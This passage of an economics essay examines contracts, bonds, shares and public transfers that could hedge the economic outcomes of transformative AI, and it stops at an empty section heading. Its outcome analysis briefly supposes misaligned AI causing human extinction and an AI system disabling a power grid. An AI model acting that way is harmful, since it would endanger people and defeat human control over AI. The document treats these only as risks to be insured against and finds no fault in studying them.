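# State-contingent contracts as hedges against uncertain outcomes of transformative AI

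## What a state-contingent contract is and which AI outcomes it could cover

A state-contingent contract is an agreement whose payments depend on which of several specified future conditions occurs. Crop and flood insurance are familiar examples. Governments, banks and insurers use larger versions to hedge against recessions, bank failures and hurricanes. Similar contracts might hedge against the effects of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. This is difficult because nobody can assign firm odds to those effects or be sure of having listed them all.

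Suppose a wheat farmer's harvest sells for $100,000 in a normal year and $40,000 in a drought. For an annual premium of $6,000, an insurer agrees to pay the farmer $60,000 if there is a drought. The farmer then ends up with $94,000 whatever the weather. Economists call each possible condition of the world a state (here, normal rain or drought) and the amount the contract pays in that state the payoff (here, nothing or $60,000). If drought comes one year in twelve, the insurer pays out $5,000 a year on average and keeps the remaining $1,000 for costs, profit and the risk of two droughts in a row. The policy leaves the farmer $1,000 a year poorer on average, but it can still be worth buying because it pays out in the year when the farmer is short of money.

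A contract's trigger is the condition under which it pays. Suppose a farmer's drought policy pays when a rain gauge in the next valley records less than a set amount. The gauge may record enough rain while the farmer's own field dries out, or the reverse. This mismatch creates basis risk, the chance that a contract pays when there is no loss or fails to pay when there is one. Counterparty risk is the chance that the party who owes the money cannot or will not pay, as when an insurer has covered every farm in the region and the drought bankrupts it. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to prevent a loss, or to measure it truthfully, once someone else bears it. For example, a fully insured farmer may put off mending the irrigation pump.

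### Triggers

An indemnity trigger depends on the insured party's actual loss. An adjuster visits the field and values the ruined wheat, and the insurer pays that amount. Basis risk is small, but the adjuster takes time and the farmer has some room to exaggerate. A parametric trigger depends on a measured quantity, such as rainfall or wind speed at a named weather station. The insurer can pay within days and the farmer cannot influence the gauge, but the farmer carries more basis risk.

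An index trigger uses a statistic that combines many people's results, such as a county's average wheat yield, the insurance industry's total losses from a storm, or national output. One farmer can hardly change a county average, which keeps moral hazard low, but a farmer whose crop fails collects nothing if the county average stays high. Most statistics that an AI contract could use are indices of this kind.

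Some contracts let a person decide whether the trigger has been met. A bank regulator, for instance, may have the power to declare that a bank is no longer viable, which triggers losses for some of the bank's lenders. A discretionary trigger can cover events that the drafters didn't foresee, but investors find it hard to price, and the official may come under heavy pressure to use the power or not to use it.

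### Four instruments

A GDP-linked bond is government debt whose interest or principal rises and falls with national output (gross domestic product, or GDP). If the interest rate is 1% plus the year's growth, the government pays 4% in a year of 3% growth and nothing in a year when output shrinks by 1%. A GDP warrant is a related but separate security, usually issued in a debt restructuring, that pays only if output passes set thresholds.

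In a catastrophe bond, the party seeking protection, called the sponsor, is often an insurer or a government. Investors put up the full sum at the start, say $100 million, which a trustee holds in safe securities, and the sponsor pays them a yearly premium. If the defined disaster strikes before the bond matures, the sponsor receives some or all of the $100 million; otherwise the investors get it back. Because the money is already set aside, the sponsor faces almost no counterparty risk. Investors weigh the premium against the expected loss, which is the average share of principal they should lose each year. A one-in-fifty yearly chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 2%.

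A contingent convertible is bank debt that turns into shares or is written off if the bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, falls too low or its regulator decides to trigger the change. Until then, investors collect interest. When the change happens, the bank receives no new cash but owes less, and the investors bear a loss that might otherwise fall on depositors or taxpayers.

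An indexed transfer is a public payment or tax whose size or start date follows a published statistic by rule. Examples are a state pension that rises each year with consumer prices and an unemployment benefit that lasts longer once the unemployment rate passes a set level. The government makes these payments to households, with no investor backing them. Indexed transfers are often not strictly contracts, and their counterparty risk is mostly political, because the legislature that wrote the rule can repeal it.

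### Four outcomes of transformative AI

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) divides the future with transformative AI into two cases. In one, AI that pursues goals matching human values pushes the growth of world output above 30% a year. In the other, AI without such goals causes human extinction. The paper shows that either prospect would raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation), because people who expect to be very rich or dead have little reason to save. This is a problem for a contract that pays out when real interest rates jump, because it would pay out whether people expected rapid growth or extinction.

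The two cases are too coarse for insurance. Wages may or may not rise in a boom, AI may disappoint its investors, and people may survive an AI catastrophe. The table lists four outcomes and the people each would hurt.

| Outcome | Who loses | Instrument aimed at the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, gains broadly shared | Savers with long-term fixed-rate bonds; workers whose trade disappears | GDP-linked bond, in the hands of savers |
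| Fast growth, collapsing labour share | Workers who own few assets; governments that tax mainly wages | Indexed transfer |
| Investment bust | Banks and other lenders; governments with falling revenue | Contingent convertible; GDP-linked bond, as a form of government debt |
| AI-caused catastrophe | Victims, their insurers, and any AI company liable for the harm | Catastrophe bond |

Some people would lose out even in the best AI outcome. If real interest rates rise as Chow and colleagues expect, old bonds with low fixed payments will fall in price, and retirees who hold them will miss out on the economic boom. A GDP-linked bond would give them a share of it.

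In the second outcome, output soars but the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls because the owners of chips, models and companies take most of the gain. GDP-linked bonds would give workers who owned them an income that rose as wages fell, but the government that sold the bonds would owe more just as its wage tax receipts shrank. Bonds that protect a treasury in a slump could therefore hurt it in this kind of boom, unless it also found a way to tax the new income.

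An investment bust would follow if companies spent heavily on data centres and the expected revenue did not arrive. The American economy already relies on this spending. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists investment first among the contributors to growth in that quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in a month when total employment fell.

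An AI catastrophe might involve a system that disables a power grid or a pathogen designed with AI's help. Catastrophe bonds could cover only disasters that leave a working financial system. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median machine-learning researcher who responded put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%. No contract can hedge against extinction, because nobody would be left to collect.

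These outcomes can also overlap or follow one another, since a bust may come after a boom and a catastrophe may interrupt either. Drafters would do better to write separate contracts, each with its own trigger, than one contract covering every outcome.

### The statistics that contracts might use

Whether a contract tied to output growth pays can depend on which estimate it uses. In November 2026, BEA estimated that US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, after 2.2% in the second. Its October estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, so a contract that paid at 4% would have paid only on the November figure. The annual rate is the growth that a full year at the quarter's pace would bring; output rose by 1.1% in the three months, as IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) explains. The releases collected in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) include four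 successive estimates for the first quarter of 2026: 2.0%, 1.6%, 2.1% and 2.5%. The estimate for the last quarter of 2025 fell from 1.4% to 0.5%.

In the latest revision, software accounted for much of the increase in estimated investment. That change came mainly from new data on software prices, which BEA uses to adjust spending for inflation. If AI makes software much cheaper or much better, software prices will be harder to estimate, and the errors will affect any contract trigger based on growth.

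US productivity, or output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the highest rate since 2020, but productivity was only 2.4% higher than in the same quarter a year earlier. A contract that referred to "productivity growth above 4%" without specifying the measure would lead to a legal dispute. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 2.2% since 1947.

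The unemployment rate fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026). Rainey reports that employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. The rate still fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, and people who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed. This creates basis risk for a benefit tied to the unemployment rate, which might never start if AI drove workers out of the labour market altogether. Letting an official decide when the benefit starts would not obviously help, since experts can disagree about the same data. One economist whom Rainey quotes called the November report "awesomely strong", while other analysts were alarmed by it.

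Workers' share of income bears most directly on the second outcome, and it is at or near record lows. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's figure for pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which measures national output by the income earned from producing it. The annual share, from BEA's *Shares of gross domestic income*, was 53.0% in 2021, 51.4% in 2024 and 50.9% in 2025. If the rest of 2026 resembles the third quarter, it will be the first year below half since 1929, when the share was 49.5%.

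BLS also publishes a labour share. Its figure for the same quarter is 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but it covers only the nonfarm business sector, whereas the 49.6% figure covers the whole economy. A contract set to trigger when the labour share fell below 50% would therefore have triggered on one official measure but not the other. Both measures have fallen, however. Among nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the year, while labour cost per unit fell by 0.8%.

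That pattern resembles the early part of an AI boom that bypasses workers, but the resemblance is weak evidence that AI is the cause. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. The labour share was also falling well before 2026. A contract on the labour share would pay out whatever caused the fall. That is probably good for workers, since lost wages hurt the same whatever the cause, but it is a defect for an investor who meant to bet on AI alone.

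### Risk, deep uncertainty and the spread of forecasts

The farmer and the insurer face risk. They do not know whether drought will come, but they know roughly how often it does from decades of rainfall records. Deep uncertainty means not knowing the odds of the possible outcomes, and perhaps not knowing all the outcomes.

Forecasts of AI-driven growth suggest that transformative AI belongs under the second heading. In their 2023 review, Chow and colleagues describe conflicting views. Some researchers predicted that AI able to automate all tasks would raise growth to 30% a year or more, and standard growth models that include human-level AI can produce infinite output in finite time. When the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists about world growth over the following decade, 64% chose a rise to between 4% and 6%, though many of them added that they expected less, and the other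 36% expected no change. In another survey, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050, while the median economist expected it after 2070.

These differences in growth compound. After ten years, an economy growing at 3% a year is 1.3 times its starting size, compared with 1.6 times at 5% and nearly 14 times at 30%. If a bond's principal tracked output, the government would have to repay $134 for every $100 borrowed under the 3% forecast and about $1,380 under the 30% forecast.

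AI has advanced a great deal since those surveys, but people still disagree. In August 2026, five people bet money on the question in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), at odds that imply a 20% chance that US output per head will grow by 15% within a year at some point before 2034.

Even under deep uncertainty, two parties can agree that one will pay the other $1 million if output doubles in five years without agreeing on how likely that is. But they need some view of the odds to agree on a price. For a hurricane bond, an expected loss of 2% gives buyer and seller a common starting point. Two careful modellers could put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 5%, which would make their fair premiums differ by a factor of fifty.

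Outcomes that nobody has thought of pose a different problem, because a trigger can only refer to conditions its drafters were able to name. They can add a clause for "any comparable event", but the contract then depends again on an official or a judge to decide whether an event is comparable.

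## Why theory favours contracting before the outcome is known

According to economic theory, two parties can insure each other against an AI boom or an AI catastrophe only while both outcomes are still possible. People who cannot settle on the odds therefore have a reason not to wait too long for better forecasts before they sign a contract.

The appendix to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people can. In the example, two people face two equally likely states. In one, the first person will have 100 units of wealth and the second 25, and in the other the amounts swap. Both people are risk-averse, meaning that an extra unit matters less to them the more they already have. Forethought represents this by setting each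 person's utility, a number for how well off they are, equal to the square root of their wealth. Without an agreement, each person has an average utility of 7.5, halfway between 10 and 5. If they agree beforehand to pool the 125 units and split them equally, each is sure of 62.5 units and a utility of 7.91.

The gain is easier to understand using the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount a person would value as highly as the gamble. Here it is 7.5 squared, or 56.25 units, so the agreement, which guarantees each person 62.5, is worth 6.25 units to them. The agreement leaves total wealth unchanged but moves some of each person's wealth from the state in which they are rich to the state in which they are poor. Once the outcome is known, one of them holds 100 units and has no reason to give up 37.5.

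Better information can do harm by arriving before people have insured each other, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. The model in *The Two Faces of Information* also includes an opposite effect, because people who know what is coming can prepare for it on their own. In that model, public information makes society worse off when insurance between people would do more good than preparation, even if the information is free and precise. Better AI forecasts would have both effects, helping students choose careers but raising the price of insuring careers that looked likely to disappear.

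Parties who would get rich or poor together can also gain from a trade if one is more risk-averse than the other. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, at even odds. Annie cares only about the average. Bob is risk-averse, and the gamble is worth about 31.6 units to him. If Bob pays Annie 30 units in the boom and Annie pays Bob 8 otherwise, Annie's average rises from 55 to 66, and the value of Bob's position to him rises to about 35.5. A treasury that sells GDP-linked bonds makes roughly the same trade as Bob.

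Annie and Bob agree on the odds, and so do the two people who pool their wealth. These trades work because people value the same unit differently in different states, so neither side has to think the other has misjudged the future.

### A race between two powers

Forethought's main example is a race between the United States and China for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI so large that its holder could take nearly all future resources. Each side controls 10 units of resources today. The winner will control 10,000 and the loser will be left with 1. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same utility. 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. At even odds, the race has an expected utility of 2 for each side, the same as 100 guaranteed units. Agreeing to split the prize would give each side 5,000.

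That fiftyfold gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the loser kept 100 units, the race would be worth 1,000 to each side. If a government valued every unit equally, the race would be worth about 5,000 to it, so it would gain nothing from the split. Leaders who want to win for the sake of winning may be closer to this case than to the logarithmic one.

Each side's odds of winning also affect which offers it will accept. A side with probability p of winning has an expected utility of 4p, so the race is worth 10^(4p) units to it, and it will refuse any smaller offer.

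| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other side accepts | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split gives each side a utility of about 3.7. The leader turns it down once 4p exceeds 3.7, at a chance of winning of about 0.92. By symmetry, the other side turns it down if the leader's chance is below about 0.08. The two sides could still reach a deal beyond those limits, but a leader with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 91% of everything.

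The range from 0.08 to 0.92 is wide enough to ease the pricing problem that deep uncertainty creates, because the two governments do not have to agree on the odds. Each could believe it had a 90% chance of winning and still prefer half for certain. The range shrinks quickly as the stakes get smaller. The two people with 100 and 25 units would agree to an even split only if neither thought their own chance of the larger amount was above 58%.

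Forethought shows that the side that is behind should be the more eager of the two to sign early, even if it hopes its luck will turn. Suppose the leader's chance is 90% and next year's news will move it to either 81% or 99%, with equal probability. Suppose also that, whenever they sign, each side gets the least it would accept plus half of what is left over. If they sign today, the trailing side gets about 3,011 units and the leader 6,989. If they wait, the trailing side gets either 4,134 or 440, a gamble worth only about 1,349 to it, while waiting is worth about 7,488 to the leader. The leader would therefore rather wait, but the trailing side can offer it 7,600 units to sign today and keep 2,400, which leaves both sides better off than waiting.

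This argument assumes that the winner would honour the contract. A reader who commented on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the argument, objected that powerful parties have often broken such promises. No court could enforce the contract against the United States or China, and sanctions would hardly deter a country about to outgrow everyone else. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in matched steps, each able to punish a small breach by the other, much as the nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites and on-site inspection. They could also hand enforcement to AI systems built to uphold the terms even against their own makers. Forethought is unsure that any of this would work, though more hopeful than not. The treaties are only modest encouragement, because they preserved a balance in which neither side could win outright,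 while this agreement would have to restrain a side that had just learned it could win.

### What a household would pay for protection

A household that lives on wages has no rival with whom to split a prize, but it can buy shares in AI companies. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) works out what those shares should be worth to it. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen gave them an outline and a set of tests, had them revise the draft repeatedly, and corrected a handful of errors by hand. Chen also wrote the preface, and warns there that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written.

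In the model a household receives a share, α, of all consumption in the economy. The rest goes to AI owners, who hold founders' stakes and other private equity that the household cannot buy. In an ordinary year total consumption grows by 2% and α stays the same. Each year there is also a probability p of a singularity, which here means a sudden jump in AI productivity that displaces the typical investor's income. In Chen's baseline the jump raises total consumption by 50% and multiplies the household's share by a displacement factor, φ, of 0.5, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

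The singularity also shifts dividends. AI shares pay 15% of all dividends at the start and 32% afterwards. Since total dividends grow by half, AI dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level and other dividends to only 1.2 times. The household's risk aversion, γ, is 4, which means that an extra dollar is worth (1/0.75)⁴, or about 3.16, times as much to it after the loss as before. AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, and it will bid up their price in advance. The price of a share, as a multiple of its yearly dividend, is

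P/D = A / (1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × (φ(1 + η))^(−γ) × Γ]

Here β (0.96) measures patience, g is ordinary growth, η is the 50% jump in consumption, ξ is the chance that a singularity kills everyone, and Γ is the factor by which the share's dividends grow in a singularity that people survive. With p at 1% and no extinction risk, A for non-AI shares is 0.905 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2), or about 0.930, so the price is 13.3 times dividends.

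The formula overstates the price of AI shares because it assumes every later singularity would multiply AI dividends as much as the first, which cannot happen as their share of the total nears 100%. With the baseline numbers, it gives a price of about 76 times dividends, compared with 26.5 in Chen's table, which is calculated by solving for the price after each successive singularity.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares (price/dividend) | Other shares (price/dividend) | Ratio |
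|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance is enough to double the price of AI shares relative to others. Extinction risk lowers the premium, because a household cannot use the dividends if it does not survive.

The market evidence for this premium is thin. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but that higher earnings explain part of the difference. Investors who expected large AI profits would have pushed prices the same way even if they weren't seeking insurance. The model also fixes the household's loss in advance, with a displacement factor of 0.5 however many AI shares the household buys. It is therefore much more informative about the hedge's price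 than about how well the hedge protects anyone.

### Owning AI shares

Even so, shares have advantages over a specially drafted contract. They have no trigger for lawyers to interpret, and the owner can sell them on any working day. Buyers do not have to agree on the odds of any outcome, since each can decide whether the market price is worth paying.

They have also become easier to buy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). It set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), and index funds may soon add the shares to ordinary American retirement accounts (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market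 debut*, 2026). The private equity that Chen's household could not buy is therefore a smaller category than when the paper appeared in July 2026. It still includes OpenAI, which now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

When a company lists, however, the public buys shares at a price that already reflects much of the company's success. Founders and early investors keep what they gained before the listing. AI companies could promise the public some of their later gains in advance, as the proposed Windfall Clause would have them do with extreme profits.

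The companies that benefit most from AI may not exist yet, so investors may be unable to buy their shares. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, model how innovation cuts the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Older generations cannot share this risk with the generations that will innovate, so diversification does not remove it. Chen's model builds on this one. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018), in *Left Behind*, add that shareholders miss part of the gain even when they own the innovating firm, because some of it goes to the innovators, who cannot sell claims on ideas they haven't had yet.

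The gap is largest among people with little to invest. Take a worker who lives on $50,000 a year and would lose a quarter of it, $12,500, in Chen's baseline singularity. At 26.5 times dividends, the worker would need about $150,000 of AI shares for the rise in dividends to replace the loss. That is three years' spending, and anyone able to put that much into a single sector was already fairly safe. If the AI boom ended in an investment bust, the shares would fall as layoffs began, leaving the worker worse off than with no hedge.

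### Why workers have no insurance against AI

In principle, an insurer could directly cover workers against losing out to new technology. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, imagine a world with perfect insurance markets, where everyone buys cover against ending up on the losing side before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. When a new technology arrives, the innovators' contracts require them to compensate the workers, so everyone gains from progress.

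Korinek and Stiglitz conclude from this that taxing the winners to help the losers partly makes up for a missing market, though people often describe such a tax as interference with the market. A complete market would have arranged much the same payments by itself. The argument depends on judging the tax from the position people were in before the innovation. Someone who already owns a successful AI company can correctly object that they never agreed to the payments.

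Wage insurance against AI would have been cheap only when AI was barely an idea, before most of today's workers were born. Korinek and Stiglitz remark that far-sighted ancestors might have written state-contingent contracts for them. By 2017 the threat was real enough that Korinek and Stiglitz expected cover to cost a worker a great deal. This rise in price is itself a loss that workers would have wanted to insure against. Cheap cover may never have been available, because by the time people could describe AI well enough to write a policy on it, its probability was no longer negligible. Forethought advises signing early, but for wage insurance the best time may have passed decades ago.

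Another problem is that the natural sellers of such insurance, the entrepreneurs who stand to gain from building AI, know far more about its progress than the workers they would insure. Workers could reasonably suspect a bad bargain. Moral hazard also arises on the sellers' side, because an entrepreneur who had signed away all the gains from an invention would have little reason to finish it.

Workers may try to stop the technology if nobody compensates them. In Chen's Proposition 3, a formal version of this claim, a sufficiently risk-averse household that cannot insure itself will pay to block AI development even when total consumption would rise and a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. The proof fails as written because the paper gives extinction a utility of zero and every living standard a negative utility, which ranks extinction above survival. Chen writes in the preface that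 the error came from the outline, which should have left extinction out of this part of the model, and that the result holds without it. The numerical example that accompanies the proposition also includes a 5% extinction risk, so it deserves little weight.

Government transfers could replace the missing insurance. The usual objection is that taxing and redistributing wastes money, but Chen replies that a large enough boom makes the waste affordable. In the paper's extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold while the household's share falls from 70% to 3.5%, which halves its consumption. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption, with 27% of the proceeds lost to waste, would leave the household with 3.5 times what it had before the boom.

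In the tenfold boom, such a tax would restore the household's old consumption even if 88% of the revenue were wasted. In the milder baseline, where output rises by half, the limit is about 40%. Abundance makes poor administration more tolerable, although a reasonably efficient tax would be enough in either case. The harder assumptions are that AI owners cannot move their wealth out of reach, that the tax does not slow the boom, and that a legislature votes for it. Chen suggests designing, in advance, transfers that a singularity would trigger. A law that did so would be an indexed transfer, and the legislature would pass it while most voters still did not know whether they would pay or receive.

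### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

Ignorance of the outcome makes an early deal attractive, but it can also make the deal foolish. Forethought takes seriously the objection that people may sell claims on the future that they would never have sold if they had understood them, and that they could not earn the wealth back once AI does most work. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, unfamiliar with shares and struggling through hyperinflation, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the country's wealth.

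Forethought's first remedy is to make people pass a test of whether they understand a deal before they can enter it. A test strict enough to stop the Russian sales would also have kept most citizens out of the market. Another remedy is a clause that voids a deal if one party seriously misjudged it when signing. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, and Forethought would allow broader grounds, perhaps with a future AI model as the judge. Whoever loses will claim to have misunderstood, so the clause works only if the judge can tell a mistake made at signing from later regret about the outcome.

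Capping the stakes looks better on the numbers. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, which limits the damage a bad decision can do. The proposal is meant for individuals, but a similar cap could apply to the race between the two powers. If each side promised the other only 10% of whatever it ended up with, the winner would have about 9,000 units and the loser about 1,001. At even odds, this is worth about 3,000 units to each side, against 100 with no deal and 5,000 with an even split. A small promise provides much of the benefit because the first units matter most to the loser. It is also easier to keep, though courts may still refuse to enforce a promise of income that does not yet exist.

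The last safeguard is an expiry date. Two powers could share only the resources they expect to use within twenty years, then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth, and Forethought thinks this may be what made the treaty possible. An expiry date limits the damage from a mistake, but it also gives up some of the insurance, since whichever power is ahead by then will dictate the new terms. Both sides may also start racing for the stronger position well before the agreement ends.

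## Why theory expects many such contracts to go unwritten

People seldom make their debts, wages or rents depend on the state of the economy, even though agreeing on such terms early appears valuable. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, point out that many debt contracts had no clause for a general slump when the 2008 financial crisis came, and that few contracts in 2020 stated what should happen in a pandemic. Such clauses might have prevented defaults that hurt both sides. Economists explain their absence in several ways, which lead to different predictions about AI contracts.

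### Outcomes that drafters cannot describe

O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a legal report on agreements meant to outlast the arrival of advanced AI, distinguishes uncertainty, indeterminacy and unfamiliarity. Uncertainty is not knowing which of several known outcomes will occur, as with a coin toss. Indeterminacy is not knowing which outcomes are possible, as when someone rolls a die without knowing how many sides it has. Unfamiliarity is having no experience of an outcome, even a certain one, as when someone is about to visit Uzbekistan for the first time. Drafters can handle uncertainty by specifying who pays in each outcome. They have no such method when they cannot list the outcomes, or when the future is so unfamiliar that they cannot tell what people will need money for.

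Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out conditions that will matter. Tirole (1999) argues in *Incomplete Contracts* that indescribable outcomes are less of an obstacle to contracting than they seem. Suppose a company hires a laboratory to invent something that neither can describe in advance. They can agree that the laboratory will describe the invention once it exists, and that the company will then either buy it for $8 million or pay nothing. If the invention turns out to be worth $10 million, the company buys it, as it would have under a contract that described the invention from the start. Maskin and Tirole (1999) generalise the point in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* to parties who cannot describe future events but can forecast the odds of their possible gains and losses, which parties under deep uncertainty cannot do.

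The laboratory's contract also fails if the two sides can renegotiate. The company can refuse to pay $8 million, wait for the laboratory to offer a new deal, and get the invention for $5 million if they split the gain evenly. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, answered Maskin and Tirole with a model that gives incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, later added that thinking through the possibilities takes effort, so people rely on rules of thumb and leave gaps in their contracts.

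Insurance is harder to arrange than the sale of an invention. The company's willingness to buy shows that the invention is useful, but anyone would accept an insurance payout, whether or not they had suffered a loss. In an example of Tirole's, a person's income will be high or low, nobody else can observe it, and the person's attitude to further gambles is the same either way, so no choice the insurer could offer would reveal the income. The insurer can cover the person only if they can name in advance the circumstances that lower the income and a court can verify them. Naming the circumstances doesn't help if they can't tell which ones will lower the income. A translator might define "AI that translates as well as a professional" quite precisely without knowing whether it would end the trade or create more work for people who check translations.

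If the main obstacle is describing the contingencies, AI contracts should either base payment on measured results such as income or output, whatever caused them, or let someone decide later. O'Keefe favours the second approach for agreements that must last. The parties would agree now to be bound by the decision an arbitrator or expert makes once the facts are known. They would also set limits on that decision in advance.

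The difficulty of describing events in advance cannot fully explain why contracts omit them, however. Lawyers can now define a financial crisis or a pandemic, and both have happened recently, but Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart know of no rush to write contracts around them. They suggest that a clause for one situation can make it harder for the parties to agree on what to do in others. Suppose an office lease halves the rent if a fifth of the city's offices stand empty. AI then lets the tenant cut most of its staff, but only a tenth of the city's offices are empty. The tenant thinks the clause shows that half rent is fair for a firm that no longer needs the space. The landlord thinks it shows that full rent is fair until the threshold is reached. Each resents any compromise and does the bare minimum for the other afterwards. With no clause, they might have split the difference. On this account,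 parties who expect to keep dealing with each other will leave AI out of their contracts even when they could define it, and those who include it will quarrel most over cases just outside the definition.

### Odds that buyers and sellers do not trust

Someone faces ambiguity if they have a range of probabilities in mind and no basis for weighing one against another. In the models that follow, an ambiguity-averse person judges each choice by the probability that makes it look worst. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, showed that such a person will neither buy nor sell a risky asset over a range of prices. Mukerji and Tallon (2001), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Financial Markets*, illustrate this with an asset that pays 1 in one state and 3 in the other. The investor thinks the chance of the higher payment is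 between 40% and 70%. When considering buying, the investor uses the 40% chance, which makes the asset worth 1.8. A seller has to make the payment, so when considering selling, the investor uses the 70% chance and expects to owe 2.4. At any price between 1.8 and 2.4, the investor neither buys nor sells.

Suppose a contract pays $100 if the labour share falls below 40% by 2032, and everyone puts the chance of that between 10% and 30%. The table leaves out risk aversion, and people with something to hedge behave differently.

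| Person | Stake without the contract | Odds the person fears | Price the person accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculator, buying | None | 10% | At most $10 |
| Speculator, selling | None | 30% | At least $30 |
| Worker, buying | Loses $100 if the share falls | 30% | At most $30 |
| AI shareholder, selling | Gains over $100 if the share falls | 10% | At least $10 |

The worker and the shareholder can trade at any price between $10 and $30, whereas two speculators cannot agree on one. The worker already fears that the share will fall and the shareholder fears that it will not, so the contract protects each against the outcome they fear. Mukerji and Tallon stress that ambiguity aversion alone does not stop people from sharing risks.

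Basis risk can stop a worker and a shareholder from trading a contract that pays the worker if the labour share falls. Suppose a statistical revision that affects neither person's income could add $40 to the payout, whether or not the labour share falls, and both people put its chance between 20% and 80%. If each assumes the least favourable chance, the worker counts on only $8 from the revision and will pay at most $38 for the contract, while the shareholder expects to owe $32 because of it and asks for at least $42. If both knew that the chance was 50%, they could trade at any price from $30 to $50.

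Spreading the money over many contracts would normally remove this kind of risk, but Mukerji and Tallon prove that under ambiguity it may not. With a hundred small contracts, each subject to its own revision, the average addition would settle somewhere between $8 and $32. Nobody could tell where, so the worker would still assume $8 and the shareholder $32.

Mukerji and Tallon contrast their model with one by the economist Truman Bewley, in which people keep what they have unless a change looks better at every probability in their range. In Bewley's model, the worker would pay at most $10 and the shareholder would ask for at least $30, so they would not sign even the contract without the revision.

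*Ambiguity Aversion and the Absence of Indexed Debt* (Mukerji and Tallon, 2000) uses the same idea to explain why lenders and borrowers rarely link loans to inflation. A price index includes goods that neither of them buys, such as housing in distant regions, and they have little idea how those prices will move. An indexed loan therefore replaces a familiar risk with one they understand less well. In the model, nobody trades indexed bonds unless inflation is high. This is consistent with the rarity of private indexed debt outside countries that have had severe inflation, where it can persist long after inflation falls. People in such countries also often write debts and rents in US dollars, which are easier to follow than an index.

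By analogy, contracts on growth or the labour share should stay rare until growth or the labour share swings violently, and should then remain in use after the swing ends. The analogy depends on the extreme assumption that people attend only to the worst odds. *Trading Ambiguity* (Mukerji, Ozsoylev and Tallon, 2018) models investors who differ in how much they dislike ambiguity, and those who dislike it least would be natural sellers of AI contracts.

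### Requests that reveal bad news

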